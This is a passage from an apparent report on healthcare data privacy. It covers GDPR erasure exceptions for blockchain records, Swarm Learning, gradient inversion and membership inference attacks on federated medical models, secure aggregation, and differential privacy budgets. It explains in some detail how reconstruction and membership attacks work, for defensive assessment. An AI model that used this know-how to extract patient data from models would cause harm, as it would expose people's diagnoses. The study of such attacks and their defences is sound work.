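### Are the remaining entries legally required logs?

In the third part of the erasure answer, Romel and colleagues recommend treating the remaining entries as audit logs, "potentially exempt from erasure" under Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR. Each of the five exceptions in Article 17(3) applies only as far as the processing is necessary for the purpose that exception names.

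| Exception | When a hospital might rely on it |
|---|---|
| (a) Freedom of expression and information | Hardly ever for patient records or access logs |
| (b) A legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public-interest task or official authority | A law requires it to keep treatment records for a set number of years |
| (c) Public interest in public health | It needs the data to monitor a serious infectious disease |
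| (d) Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics | Erasure would make a study impossible or seriously impair it |
| (e) Legal claims | It needs proof of a patient's permission while the patient can still sue |

To use the first half of exception (b), the hospital must name a law that binds it and requires it to keep these particular data. Romel and colleagues cite the audit requirement in HIPAA, but HIPAA is a US law, and the obligation must come from EU or member state law.

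Even if national law requires a hospital to log who opens each patient's file and keep the log for five years, the events on the Ethereum chain might not qualify. Romel and colleagues make clear that these events show who received permission to read a record, not who read it. The contract has an optional function for recording access, but a doctor can decrypt a file without using it. The hospital would need another log to satisfy the law, which makes it harder to argue that the one on Ethereum is necessary.

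The law would also have to justify making the log public. A duty to keep a log for inspectors doesn't require the hospital to publish it, and the hospital could meet that duty with its own protected database.

The exemption would also end after five years, while the entries would stay on the chain. EU anti-money-laundering law already sets such a period, requiring firms to keep certain data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) explained that firms can delete the data after that period unless another law requires them to keep it.

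Exception (e) may suit some entries better. If a patient complains that a doctor read a file without permission, the signed grant could be the doctor's best defence. But this exception, too, justifies keeping the grant only while a claim is realistic, and a copy in the hospital's database would be equally useful in court.

The argument for Dwarna is stronger under exception (d), since the GDPR sometimes allows researchers to keep data despite an erasure request, as Mamo and colleagues point out. The biobank would still have to show that losing one donor's consent history would seriously impair a study. That seems doubtful for a donor who joined and left before the researchers used the sample.

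### When consent is the wrong legal ground

In both systems, patients' control over their data counts as a form of consent. Romel and colleagues say that the signed messages provide "explicit, informed, unambiguous consent" with cryptographic proof. The signature proves that somebody used the patient's private key, but not that the patient understood the request or felt free to refuse.

The EDPB recommends against relying on consent for processing that requires transactions with individuals if the parties' personal data can't be deleted from the blockchain. In the Ethereum system, the patient and the doctor are the parties to every grant, and their addresses stay on the chain. A hospital following this recommendation would therefore not use consent as its legal ground for the system.

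It could choose another legal ground, since the GDPR also allows the processing of health data for medical care. The patient's signature would then work as an access control. Changing the ground would not make the permanent entries lawful, because the EDPB says that neither a technical choice nor the patient's consent can restrict patients' rights.

Dwarna could satisfy the recommendation if deleting the off-chain link made a donor's entries anonymous. When a donor withdraws consent to a study, however, the software's ordinary procedure is to add a "false" entry and keep the link and the earlier entries. The EDPB requires controllers to delete or anonymise personal data stored on the basis of consent once the person withdraws consent. The biobank would therefore need a separate legal ground for keeping the consent history, such as its duty to demonstrate that earlier research was lawful.

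Donors must also pass a short test about the study and their rights before they give or withdraw consent. The test helps to ensure that consent is informed, but that reason doesn't apply to withdrawal, and donors who fail cannot withdraw through the portal. Dropping the test for withdrawal would be an easy improvement.

### What researchers measure

Li, Lohachab and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy preservation in blockchain-based healthcare data sharing*, reviewed 334 papers published up to 2024 and found that only eight (2.4%) assessed regulatory compliance. Two of the eight claimed full compliance, one with the GDPR and the other with HIPAA. Four of the papers that discuss the GDPR mention the conflict between immutability and erasure. Their usual solution is to delete or re-encrypt the off-chain data and revoke access, although the pointers remain recoverable in theory.

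Li and colleagues also rated how close the designs were to practical use, on a nine-level scale that NASA originally developed. Most were at level 3, a proof of concept that researchers test in simulations or with synthetic data. They say most of these level 3 studies assert compliance without outside validation. At level 4, laboratory testing under simulated clinical conditions, the review counts 37 designs in one place and 29 in another. Only one design reached level 5, after a preliminary trial in a Chinese health-monitoring programme, and none went further. The review covers only academic papers, so it may have missed more advanced commercial products.

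Dwarna and the Ethereum system fit this pattern. The Ethereum paper appeared too late to be included in the review, but its tests used synthetic patients on a trial network, so they correspond to level 3.

| | Dwarna | Ethereum record system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No figures | A doctor can open a 1 MB record in 0.7 seconds from a cloud service, or 1.4 seconds from IPFS |
| Cost | No figures | About $7 per grant on the main Ethereum network, at the prices assumed |
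| Security | Systematic lists of security and privacy threats, with the defences against them | Outline proofs that outsiders cannot read records, alter them unnoticed or forge permissions |
| Erasure | Argued from the design | Argued from the design |

The Ethereum measurements suggest that doctors would not have to wait long for a record. The proofs are also useful, but they assume the standard cryptography is secure, and they cover the contents of records, not the pattern of grants. Romel and colleagues discuss how that pattern can leak elsewhere in the paper, but their summary of threats omits it and lists no remaining risk of unauthorised access.

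They do not report the cost of an erasure request, but their figures allow an estimate. Updating one record uses 45,123 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, which comes to about $4 at the assumed prices. Blanking the pointers to 50 records one by one would therefore cost roughly $200, and the old pointers would still be in the event log.

Stamatellis and colleagues, who criticised MedRec, took a similar approach in their own system. They measured how quickly it reads and writes records, and described it as compliant with the right to be forgotten. A hash stays on the ledger after a deletion, but they say that linking it to the patient is computationally infeasible. Their claim holds only if the hash's input includes a secret random value.

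Researchers could test erasure with a fictitious patient, like the four hospitals with the consent ledger. For the Ethereum system, they would also give a fictitious oncologist access and revoke it before the erasure. One tester would keep the oncologist's private key and try to open the record after the revocation and again after the erasure. Another would get only the chain and a few facts a colleague might know, such as an appointment date, and try to identify the patient and guess the diagnosis.

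## Swarm Learning: hospitals training a model together through a blockchain

In Swarm Learning, hospitals train one AI model together and coordinate through a blockchain that stores neither patient records nor pointers to them. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*. Several of them worked at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which licenses the software. They wrote that the method "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design", because the records stay in the hospital that collected them. But the hospitals exchange model weights trained on those records, and these weights can reveal information about the patients.

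### From federated learning to a swarm

Swarm Learning is a form of federated learning. In standard federated learning, a central server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns the new weights. The server averages them, sends out the result and repeats the process until the model stops improving. A hospital with 20 leukaemia patients can then use a model trained on data from thousands.

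Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues objected that a central server concentrates power and makes the network less tolerant of faults. In their version, as *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* explains, the members elect one of themselves to do the server's job, and the role passes to others as training goes on. A round works like this:

1. A new hospital enrols through a smart contract on a permissioned blockchain and obtains the current model.
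2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients until it reaches an agreed stopping point.
3. The hospital records on the blockchain that it is ready. Once enough hospitals have checked in, the software elects a leader, according to *Secure Parameter Merging Using Homomorphic Encryption For Swarm Learning*, a patent application.
4. The leader collects the hospitals' weights and merges them.
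5. Every hospital receives the merged weights and starts the next round from them.

According to HPE's *Frequently asked questions*, training pauses if the number of available hospitals falls below a set minimum. A hospital that drops out can return later, load the latest model and continue.

In an invented example of the merging step, three hospitals have each trained the same model, and one of its weights has come out differently at each:

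| Hospital | Patients | Weight after local training | Patients × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 | 180 |
| C | 600 | 0.70 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 640 |

The weighted average is 640 divided by 1,000, or 0.64. A simple average would be 0.57, because it gives hospital A as much influence as hospital C. The leader repeats the calculation for every weight in the model. The formula printed in the 2021 article also divides by the number of hospitals, which would give 0.21, lower than any hospital's own value. This is presumably a misprint.

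Most of the 2021 experiments used the simple average. HPE's software now uses the weighted average by default and also offers the median, which is less sensitive to errors. If hospital A sent 40 instead of 0.40 by mistake, the weighted average would rise to 4.6, but the median would be 0.70.

### What goes on the chain

HPE's project page, *swarm learning*, states that the software writes only metadata, not the model, to the blockchain. One set of nodes runs the chain, a private Ethereum network, and uses it to track progress. Another set exchanges and merges the weights.

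| Information | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Patient records | Nowhere; they stay in the hospital |
| Each hospital's trained weights | To the leader, outside the blockchain |
| Merged weights | To every hospital, outside the blockchain |
| Enrolment, check-ins and training progress | Onto the blockchain |

Swarm Learning avoids the main difficulty of the health ledgers because its blockchain holds nothing about individual patients that a hospital might have to erase. Any lasting trace of a patient is in the merged model, and every member has a copy.

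### The 2021 experiments

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the method on four medical problems. For three of them, they used transcriptomes, which are measurements of how active thousands of genes are in a blood sample.

| Problem | Data | Simulated hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Blood samples from more than 12,000 people | 3 to 32 |
| Tuberculosis | 1,999 blood samples | 3 or 6 |
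| COVID-19 | Two sets, of 2,143 and 2,400 blood samples | 3 or more |
| Lung abnormalities | 95,831 chest X-rays | 3 |

For leukaemia, tuberculosis and the X-rays, the jointly trained model was more accurate than any model trained at a single site. It was about as good as a model trained on all the data in one place, which did slightly better in one leukaemia test and slightly worse in one tuberculosis test.

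The benefit of joint training was clearest in a COVID-19 test that used data from six European medical centres. Models trained at one centre could not classify samples from the others, but the joint model could. In an easier COVID-19 test, with cases spread evenly, the single-site models already did very well, so joint training could add little.

The researchers ran every simulation on two HPE servers, with a separate software container representing each hospital, so no hospitals actually trained a model together. The results are good evidence that merging weights produces accurate classifiers, but they don't measure how much the shared weights reveal.

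### Later medical uses

The largest attempt to bring swarm learning into hospitals is ODELIA, an EU-funded project on detecting breast cancer in MRI scans. It planned to create a blockchain through which institutions across Europe could train models together. According to EIBIR, a European institute for imaging research, nobody had previously applied swarm learning to medical AI in a large real-world setting. Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to breast MRI in *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*. *SwarmMAP* uses it to identify cell types from the gene activity of single cells.

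Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, asked how much one more hospital improves the model and found that no earlier study had measured this. The answer matters for data minimisation because, if a tenth hospital adds almost nothing, it will struggle to show that using its patients' data is necessary.

### Working back from the weights to the patient

The leader can sometimes reconstruct a record from the weights a hospital sends. Researchers call this gradient inversion, because the attacker works back from the gradients used in training.

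Suppose the earlier model, which predicted a hospital stay from a severity score, has a second weight, *b*, so that the predicted stay is *w* × severity + *b*. At the start, *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0. A hospital trains the model on one patient, who had a severity score of 2 and stayed 3 days. The model predicts 1 day, which is 2 days too low. The gradients are −8 for *w* and −4 for *b*, so with a step size of 0.05 the new weights are 0.9 and 0.2.

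The leader knows the old weights and receives the new ones, so it can calculate that *w* rose by 0.4 and *b* by 0.2. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives 2, the patient's severity. With a single patient, this works whenever the prediction is wrong, because the gradient for *w* is always the gradient for *b* times the severity. If the leader also knows the step size, it can work out that the prediction was 2 days too low and that the patient therefore stayed 3 days.

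Suppose the hospital averages the gradients of two patients, the second with a severity of 1 and a stay of 2 days. Then *w* rises by 0.275 and *b* by 0.175. The ratio of these increases is 1.57, which matches neither patient's severity. Averaging does not protect patients completely, though, because a real network has millions of weights and each one gives the attacker another equation.

With images, the attacker starts with a random or average picture and calculates how training on it would change the weights. A program then adjusts the picture until the calculated change matches the one the hospital sent.

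The batch size, meaning the number of images whose gradients the hospital averages at each step, is therefore important. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), the first attack to recover accurate pixels, in 2019, worked on batches of up to eight. *See through Gradients* (2021) reported recovering individual images of 224 × 224 pixels from batches of up to 48. Those images were everyday photographs from a standard research collection.

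### Tests on medical images

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) tried the attack on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They simulated nine hospitals. Eight had between 8 and 512 training images each and used batches of four or eight, and the ninth had a single image.

Their attacker had access to the central server, and so to the current model, the training settings and every hospital's update. The attacker also had the running averages that many image networks keep of their internal signals, and started from an average X-ray from another public dataset.

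Even with all this, the attacker recovered an identifiable X-ray only from the hospital with one image. The pictures recovered from the other eight hospitals looked like chest X-rays but matched none in the training set. If the attacker lacked the current model or did not account for the running averages, the attack failed against the single image too.

Other studies agree that realistic settings weaken the attack. *Enabling End-to-End Secure Federated Learning in Biomedical Research on Heterogeneous Computing Environments* (2023) describes the most vulnerable case as training on a single image, with a batch size of one, for one round. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that larger batches, higher-resolution images and more complex networks reduce the quality of reconstructed images, and that doubling the resolution hinders the attacker more than doubling the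 batch size.

The 2025 study found that the attack works less well on a better-trained model, whereas Hatamizadeh and colleagues got more detailed reconstructions late in training. Their attack used the running averages, which may explain the difference. A hospital should therefore test updates from both early and late rounds.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also proposed a leakage measure that hospitals could use for such a test. It scores the attacker's starting picture and the reconstruction on how similar each is to the patient's real X-ray. In one case the starting picture was an average X-ray, which scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 means identical. They suggest treating the setting as safe if the reconstruction scores no higher than the starting picture. The score covers the whole image, so it could miss a small identifying detail such as a name printed in the corner, and hospitals should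 remove such text before training whatever the score.

Given these results, gradient inversion is a modest risk for a large hospital that trains on thousands of images between merges. The risk is greater for a small clinic with a handful of rare cases, the kind of member that also gains most from joint training. As a simple safeguard, the software could withhold weights until the clinic has trained on a minimum number of patients over several steps.

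Everyone who wrote the X-ray study worked at NVIDIA, which develops federated learning software, but the independent findings on batch size agree with the study's. A more serious limitation is that the study's attacker followed the training procedure and only inspected the updates it received. In 2021 Liam Fowl and colleagues showed that a server that secretly modifies the model can make updates reveal individual training examples, even from large batches.

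Swarm Learning increases the number of possible attackers because every hospital that becomes leader may see each hospital's separate update. With a central server, one organisation sees them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest hiding the current model as one defence, but this would not stop a curious member of a swarm, because all members hold that model and run the same program.

### Secure aggregation

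Secure aggregation lets the leader calculate the merged weights without seeing any hospital's own. In one common method, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Hospitals A and B might agree on 73, A and C on 15, and B and C on 58. Each then hides its figure from the last column of the merging example:

| Hospital | True value | Random numbers | Value sent to the leader |
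|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 73 + 15 | 128 |
| B | 180 | − 73 + 58 | 165 |
| C | 420 | − 15 − 58 | 347 |
| Total | 640 | 0 | 640 |

The random numbers cancel, so the leader still gets 640 and a merged weight of 0.64. Real systems draw the numbers from a huge range and let the totals wrap around, like hours on a clock, so nobody can learn anything about a hospital's true value from the one it sends. Another method is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The patent application on Swarm Learning describes this method, with the leader distributing only the decrypted result of the merge.

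Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but not their total. If A and B share their values, they can subtract 40 and 180 from 640 to get C's 420, then divide by C's 600 patients to get its exact weight, 0.70. With only two hospitals, each can find the other's value by subtracting its own from the total. Secure aggregation therefore needs several hospitals that are unlikely to collude.

Masking also makes errors harder to find. The leader sees only masked values, so it cannot detect that one hospital has sent 40 instead of 0.40, and it cannot simply take the median. If a hospital drops out during a round, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the others need a way to remove them.

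Finally, every member receives the merged model, which may have memorised data from unusual patients. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, and membership inference works on the finished model however the hospitals trained it. The usual defence is to add noise during training.

### Does joint training need a blockchain?

The blockchain does not contribute to these protections, because the weights do not pass through it. HPE says the blockchain's main purpose is to give all nodes a consistent view of the system without a central coordinator.

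A coordinator that the hospitals trust could do the same with an ordinary database. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) connected university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to a central server in Darmstadt, with no ledger. The hospitals trained a model to outline tissue types in microscope images of tumours. On colorectal cancer, its overlap with the correct outlines was 0.754, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.719 for a model trained on the pooled data. That difference means little with only 12 training cases, but the study ran across real hospital networks, unlike the 2021 experiments. It used public images, so no hospital's confidential records were at risk.

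Hospitals may also want proof of who contributed what. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* proposes recording a hash of every update on a blockchain, so that anyone can check that the update hasn't changed since submission. An append-only log like the one DeepMind planned would do this equally well if its entries were signed. Neither method would show that a hospital trained honestly, because a false update also has a valid hash.

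HPE's blockchain is a weak audit trail in its standard configuration, because the software does not preserve the chain unless users set up permanent storage. The network is also not fully decentralised, because it typically relies on a single licence server.

Even electing a leader does not require a blockchain. Distributed databases do it with protocols such as Raft, although these assume that computers may fail but will not deliberately send false messages. *Simplified Swarm Learning Framework for Robust and Scalable Diagnostic Services* (2025) removed the blockchain from swarm learning for cancer images, on the grounds that it was a serious barrier for non-technical users and smaller organisations. In that design, hospitals communicate directly with each other.

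*Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care*, a tutorial, reports that blockchain-based federated learning comes within about 2–3% of the accuracy of central training. A ledger that records check-ins or hashes does not change the model's weights, so hospitals training together could expect the same accuracy without it. Advocates sometimes credit the ledger with benefits that come from joint training.

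Here too, a blockchain is most useful to members who cannot agree on a coordinator, such as competing companies. Public hospitals can usually agree on one, but they still have to trust one another, and software does not create that trust. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* concludes, after three years of work building a network across nine Nordic and Baltic institutions, that success depended far more on governance and trust than on sophisticated algorithms.

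### HealthChain and Substra

The French project HealthChain began with a ledger, which its software later dropped. The AI company Owkin and several hospitals, including Institut Curie in Paris and Centre Léon Bérard in Lyon, used federated learning to predict how patients with triple-negative breast cancer, a rare and aggressive form, would respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. Ogier du Terrail, Léopold and colleagues (2021) reported in *Collaborative Federated Learning behind Hospitals' Firewalls for Predicting Histological Response* that joint training gave better predictions than training at one centre.

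The training ran on Substra, open-source software that coordinated it through Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain. Ogier du Terrail told VentureBeat that the ledger made every operation traceable. Owkin argued that the ledger also protected partners from attacks through one another and through Owkin itself. This mattered in MELLODDY, where ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation body that hosts Substra, said the software needed no "single trusted actor".

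Substra now relies on a central program, the orchestrator, which stores its data in an ordinary database and which Substra calls the "single source of truth". Version 0.34.0 was the last to use the Hyperledger component, *hlf-k8s*, whose code the project archived in February 2024. The next version removed the ledger mode from the documentation, according to Substra's *Changelog*.

The developers give no reason for the change in the archived code or the changelog, so it doesn't prove that the ledger failed. It does show that they now consider a central coordinator sufficient for work they once gave to a blockchain. Users of the current version have to trust whoever runs the orchestrator, a dependence that Owkin had argued the ledger would remove.

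### Who is the controller?

As with the consent ledger, each hospital is the controller for its own patients' data, and the hospitals are probably joint controllers of the training they plan together. This holds even though there is no central server and no hospital sees another's records. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a Facebook fan page, that joint controllers need not all have access to the data.

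An outside organisation that runs a central server for the hospitals is normally their processor, unless it helps decide the purpose of the processing, for example because it wants to sell the model. A supplier that only licenses software and handles no personal data is neither controller nor processor.

The hospitals in a swarm also need to agree on what the leader may do with the updates it receives. If the leader could reasonably reconstruct a patient's image from the updates, they are personal data, and sending them is a disclosure that needs a legal ground. The agreement could require secure aggregation, set a minimum number of patients behind each update, and oblige the leader to delete the updates after merging them.

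Erasure needs a joint procedure too. Suppose a patient makes a valid request for hospital B to remove a scan from the training data. Hospital B can delete the scan, but the merged model at the other hospitals has already been trained on it. A record of the training rounds shows when hospital B took part but doesn't show how the scan changed the model's weights. If the hospitals cannot show that the model retains no personal data about the patient, they may have to retrain it together, which is possible only if they have all kept their training data.

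## Differential privacy in medical imaging

Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what the finished model reveals about individual patients, which secure aggregation does not do. More noise gives patients stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues measured the trade-off between privacy and accuracy on three collections of medical images. They found that even an amount of noise so small that most privacy researchers consider it meaningless stopped a strong attack from reconstructing the images, with almost no loss of accuracy. The dispute is over whether a hospital may rely on the failure of known attacks or needs a guarantee that also covers attacks not yet invented.

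### What the guarantee means

Take a training program *M* and two datasets, *D* and *D′*, which are identical except that only one of them contains a certain patient's record. Because the program uses random numbers, it can produce many different models from the same data. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set *S* of possible models:

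Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. Researchers call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. They usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

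Unlike removing names, differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds no matter what else an attacker knows or how they use the finished model. But it limits only what an attacker can learn because a person's own record was included. If a model learns from other patients that smoking damages the lungs, anyone can apply that knowledge to a smoker whose record was never in the data.

### Training with noise

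The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). The earlier model that predicted a hospital stay from a severity score can illustrate one step. Its weight *w* starts at 0.5, where the gradient is −8 for the first patient and −3 for the second.

1. The program clips each gradient to a maximum size, here 4. The first patient's −8 becomes −4, and the second patient's −3 stays as it is, so the total is −7.
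2. It adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit. If the noise happens to be 2, the total becomes −5 and the average −2.5. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 0.625. Without clipping and noise, it would have risen to 0.775.
3. It calculates how much of the privacy budget the training has used so far, and stops when the budget runs out.

Clipping prevents any patient, however unusual, from changing the total by more than 4. Without the first patient, the total before noise would have been −3 instead of −7. Someone who sees only the noisy total of −5 cannot tell whether that patient was included, because −5 is equally far from both.

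The same noise distorts the average much less in a large batch. With 1,000 patients, noise of 2 shifts the average by only 0.002. Hospitals with little data therefore lose the most accuracy.

The simplest way to track the privacy budget is to add up the ε and δ of every step, but this greatly overstates the loss of privacy over thousands of small steps. In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2026), a review of 74 studies, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues explain that with tighter methods the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps then use about ten times as much of the budget.

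Once training ends, doctors can use the model as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget, because their queries don't access the patient records. Further training on the records does use more of it. Part of the review suggests that queries do too, but its theory section confirms that this happens only if the system goes back to the records or adds noise to each answer.

DP-SGD software usually clips the gradient of each image, not of each patient. If a patient contributed five X-rays, a guarantee of ε = 1 per image could weaken to ε = 5 for the patient, with a larger δ. Ziller and colleagues calculated their budgets per image because their largest dataset doesn't record which images belong to the same patient.

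### The limit on membership inference

Membership inference works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. The attacker runs a patient's record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below some threshold. As *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains, attackers can learn to distinguish training records from others by training "shadow" models of their own, for which they know whose records were used.

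The true-positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members. If *S* in the definition is the set of models that lead the attacker to guess "member", the definition becomes:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is small enough to ignore.

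| ε | e^ε | Largest share of members the attacker can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 100% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Swapping the two datasets in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%, which hardly helps. The guarantee at ε = 8 meaningfully restricts only attackers who need to be almost certain. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they can identify at most 30% of members.

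Suppose an attacker has scans of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training set of an HIV clinic's model. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker wrongly flags about 90 of the other 9,000. At ε = 1, the attacker correctly flags at most 27 of the 1,000, so a flagged person has at most a 23% chance of being a patient of the clinic. At ε = 8, the attacker might flag all 1,000, and the chance could reach 92%. These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less accurate.

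### What Ziller and colleagues tested

The study used three very different datasets. Some of the sizes below come from its preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023).

| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | More than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images | Sort images into 165 classes |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 photographs of skin lesions | Decide whether a lesion needs immediate treatment |
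| MSD Liver | 131 CT scans | Outline the liver and its tumours |

Ziller and colleagues considered three attackers and calculated a mathematical upper limit on success for two of them. The worst-case attacker has unlimited computing power, can manipulate the training and already has the image in question. The "relaxed" attacker lacks the image but has a tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and only has to recognise whether it succeeded.

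The third attacker, which the researchers called realistic, is a dishonest server in federated learning that redesigns the model and makes each hospital train on one image at a time. It knows the size of the images but not what they show. The researchers ran this attack and counted an image as reconstructed if its similarity to the original was above 80%.

The next table gives the models' scores. For the first two datasets, 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. For the liver scans, the score is the overlap with the correct outline.

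| Task | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | ε = 10⁹ (RadImageNet: 10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 71.8 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| Liver | 91.6 | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| Liver tumours | 28.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 |

At ε = 1, the model trained on more than a million images kept 90% of its score, while the skin model performed close to chance and the tumour model failed completely. At the very large privacy budgets in the last column, the losses nearly disappeared.

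At ε = 8, the worst-case attacker could reconstruct at most 0.04% of RadImageNet, 1.2% of the skin images and 18% of the liver scans. The limits for the relaxed attacker were 0.01%, 0.04% and 3.7%. For the budgets in the last column, both limits were 100%, so they guaranteed no protection. The realistic attack still recovered no images at those budgets, although it recovered nearly all of them from models trained without differential privacy. The protection failed at ε = 10¹⁵, where the attack reconstructed 39% of the liver scans with an error of at most 10%.

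### Why so little noise stops reconstruction

The dishonest server uses the same method as the leader in the swarm example, which recovered a severity score by dividing one gradient by another. To recover an image, the server must repeat the division for every pixel, and noise makes each result inaccurate.

Suppose the gradient of one image consists of a million equally large numbers and is clipped to a total length of 1. Each number is then 0.001. In the skin experiment with ε = 10⁹, the noise on each number was about 0.02 times the clipping limit, or 20 times as large as the number itself, so the server cannot read the pixels.

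An attacker who already has the image can calculate the gradient it would produce and compare it with all million noisy numbers at once. Most of the noise cancels out in this comparison, leaving a signal of 1 against noise of about 0.02. The attacker can therefore almost certainly discover that the image was in the training data, even when there is enough noise to protect its pixels.

Future reconstruction attacks might do better because neighbouring pixels in a medical image are related. An attacker with a good model of what such images look like could use those relations to remove some of the noise.

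### Is the failure of known attacks enough?

Ziller and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee is designed to stop an unlikely attacker. Anyone who tests whether an X-ray was in the training set already has the X-ray, so they learn little more from the model. Patients are probably more worried about strangers recovering their images. If hospitals believe only ε = 1 counts as privacy, they may decide the loss of accuracy is too great and use no differential privacy at all. The researchers call that choice "negligent" and prefer even a very large privacy budget. But they warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget, since later attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits.

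*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting a record's presence in the training data is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the training records were de-identified. It recommends that testers also consider how much the attacker had to know beforehand.

However, learning that a person's record was in the training data can reveal a diagnosis, as in the HIV clinic example, and an employer might already have a chest X-ray from a job medical that it could use to check. Mohammadi and colleagues consider membership inference particularly serious in healthcare for this reason.

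A limit on membership inference also limits stronger attacks. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the training data cannot extract it either. Testing a model against one reconstruction attack does not show that it would resist another.

Privacy attacks are improving. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites work from 2022 showing that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates how much models leak. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adapted membership inference to models that generate medical images. Its attack outperformed existing ones by correcting for differences in how hard images are to reproduce.

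*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that testers can often demonstrate a privacy loss within 30% of the proven budget, which suggests that the mathematical limits are not just overly cautious. Some of these tests assume an attacker who controls or observes the training from inside. This supports Ziller and colleagues' point that the worst case is rare, but the tests still show that the leak is real for an attacker with that access.

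A hospital can accept Ziller and colleagues' practical advice, but it should describe a budget as large as ε = 10⁹ as a tested defence against certain reconstruction attacks, which it should name, and not as a privacy guarantee. If being in the training set would reveal a diagnosis, the hospital needs a budget small enough to limit membership inference as well.

### Smaller budgets now cost less accuracy

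The case for huge privacy budgets depends on how much accuracy models lose with small ones, and researchers have since reduced that loss. Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues compared five starting points for training on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They scored each model by the probability, in percent, that it ranks an X-ray with a certain finding above one without it, so guessing would score 50.

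| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Model trained on labelled photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Model trained on unlabelled web images | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Model trained on chest X-rays without privacy | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Model trained on chest X-rays with ε = 7.93 | 84.4 | 77.2 |

A model that already recognises chest X-rays needs only small changes, so noise disrupts training less. On two of the datasets, the researchers also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. This roughly halved the remaining loss.

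The best starting model was trained on 153,255 X-rays of other patients without differential privacy, and the budget of 1 does not protect those patients. Protecting them too lowers performance by about five points, as the last row shows. Ziller and colleagues had ruled out starting from models trained on non-public medical images because of this risk.

The result may also overstate the benefit of starting from chest X-rays, because the model had already learned the same five findings it was later tested on. The model that started from labelled photographs did slightly better, with 67.4 against 66.2, on an intensive care dataset that the researchers had left out of the private training. A hospital that works with unusual images or rare diseases should expect a smaller benefit.

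Across the literature, Mohammadi and colleagues found that models usually remain clinically useful at privacy budgets (ε) near 10, particularly in imaging, but often lose substantial accuracy near 1. In one study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to 43% at ε = 3.

### Auditing a claimed ε

An auditor can turn the membership formula around. If an attack catches more members than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false.

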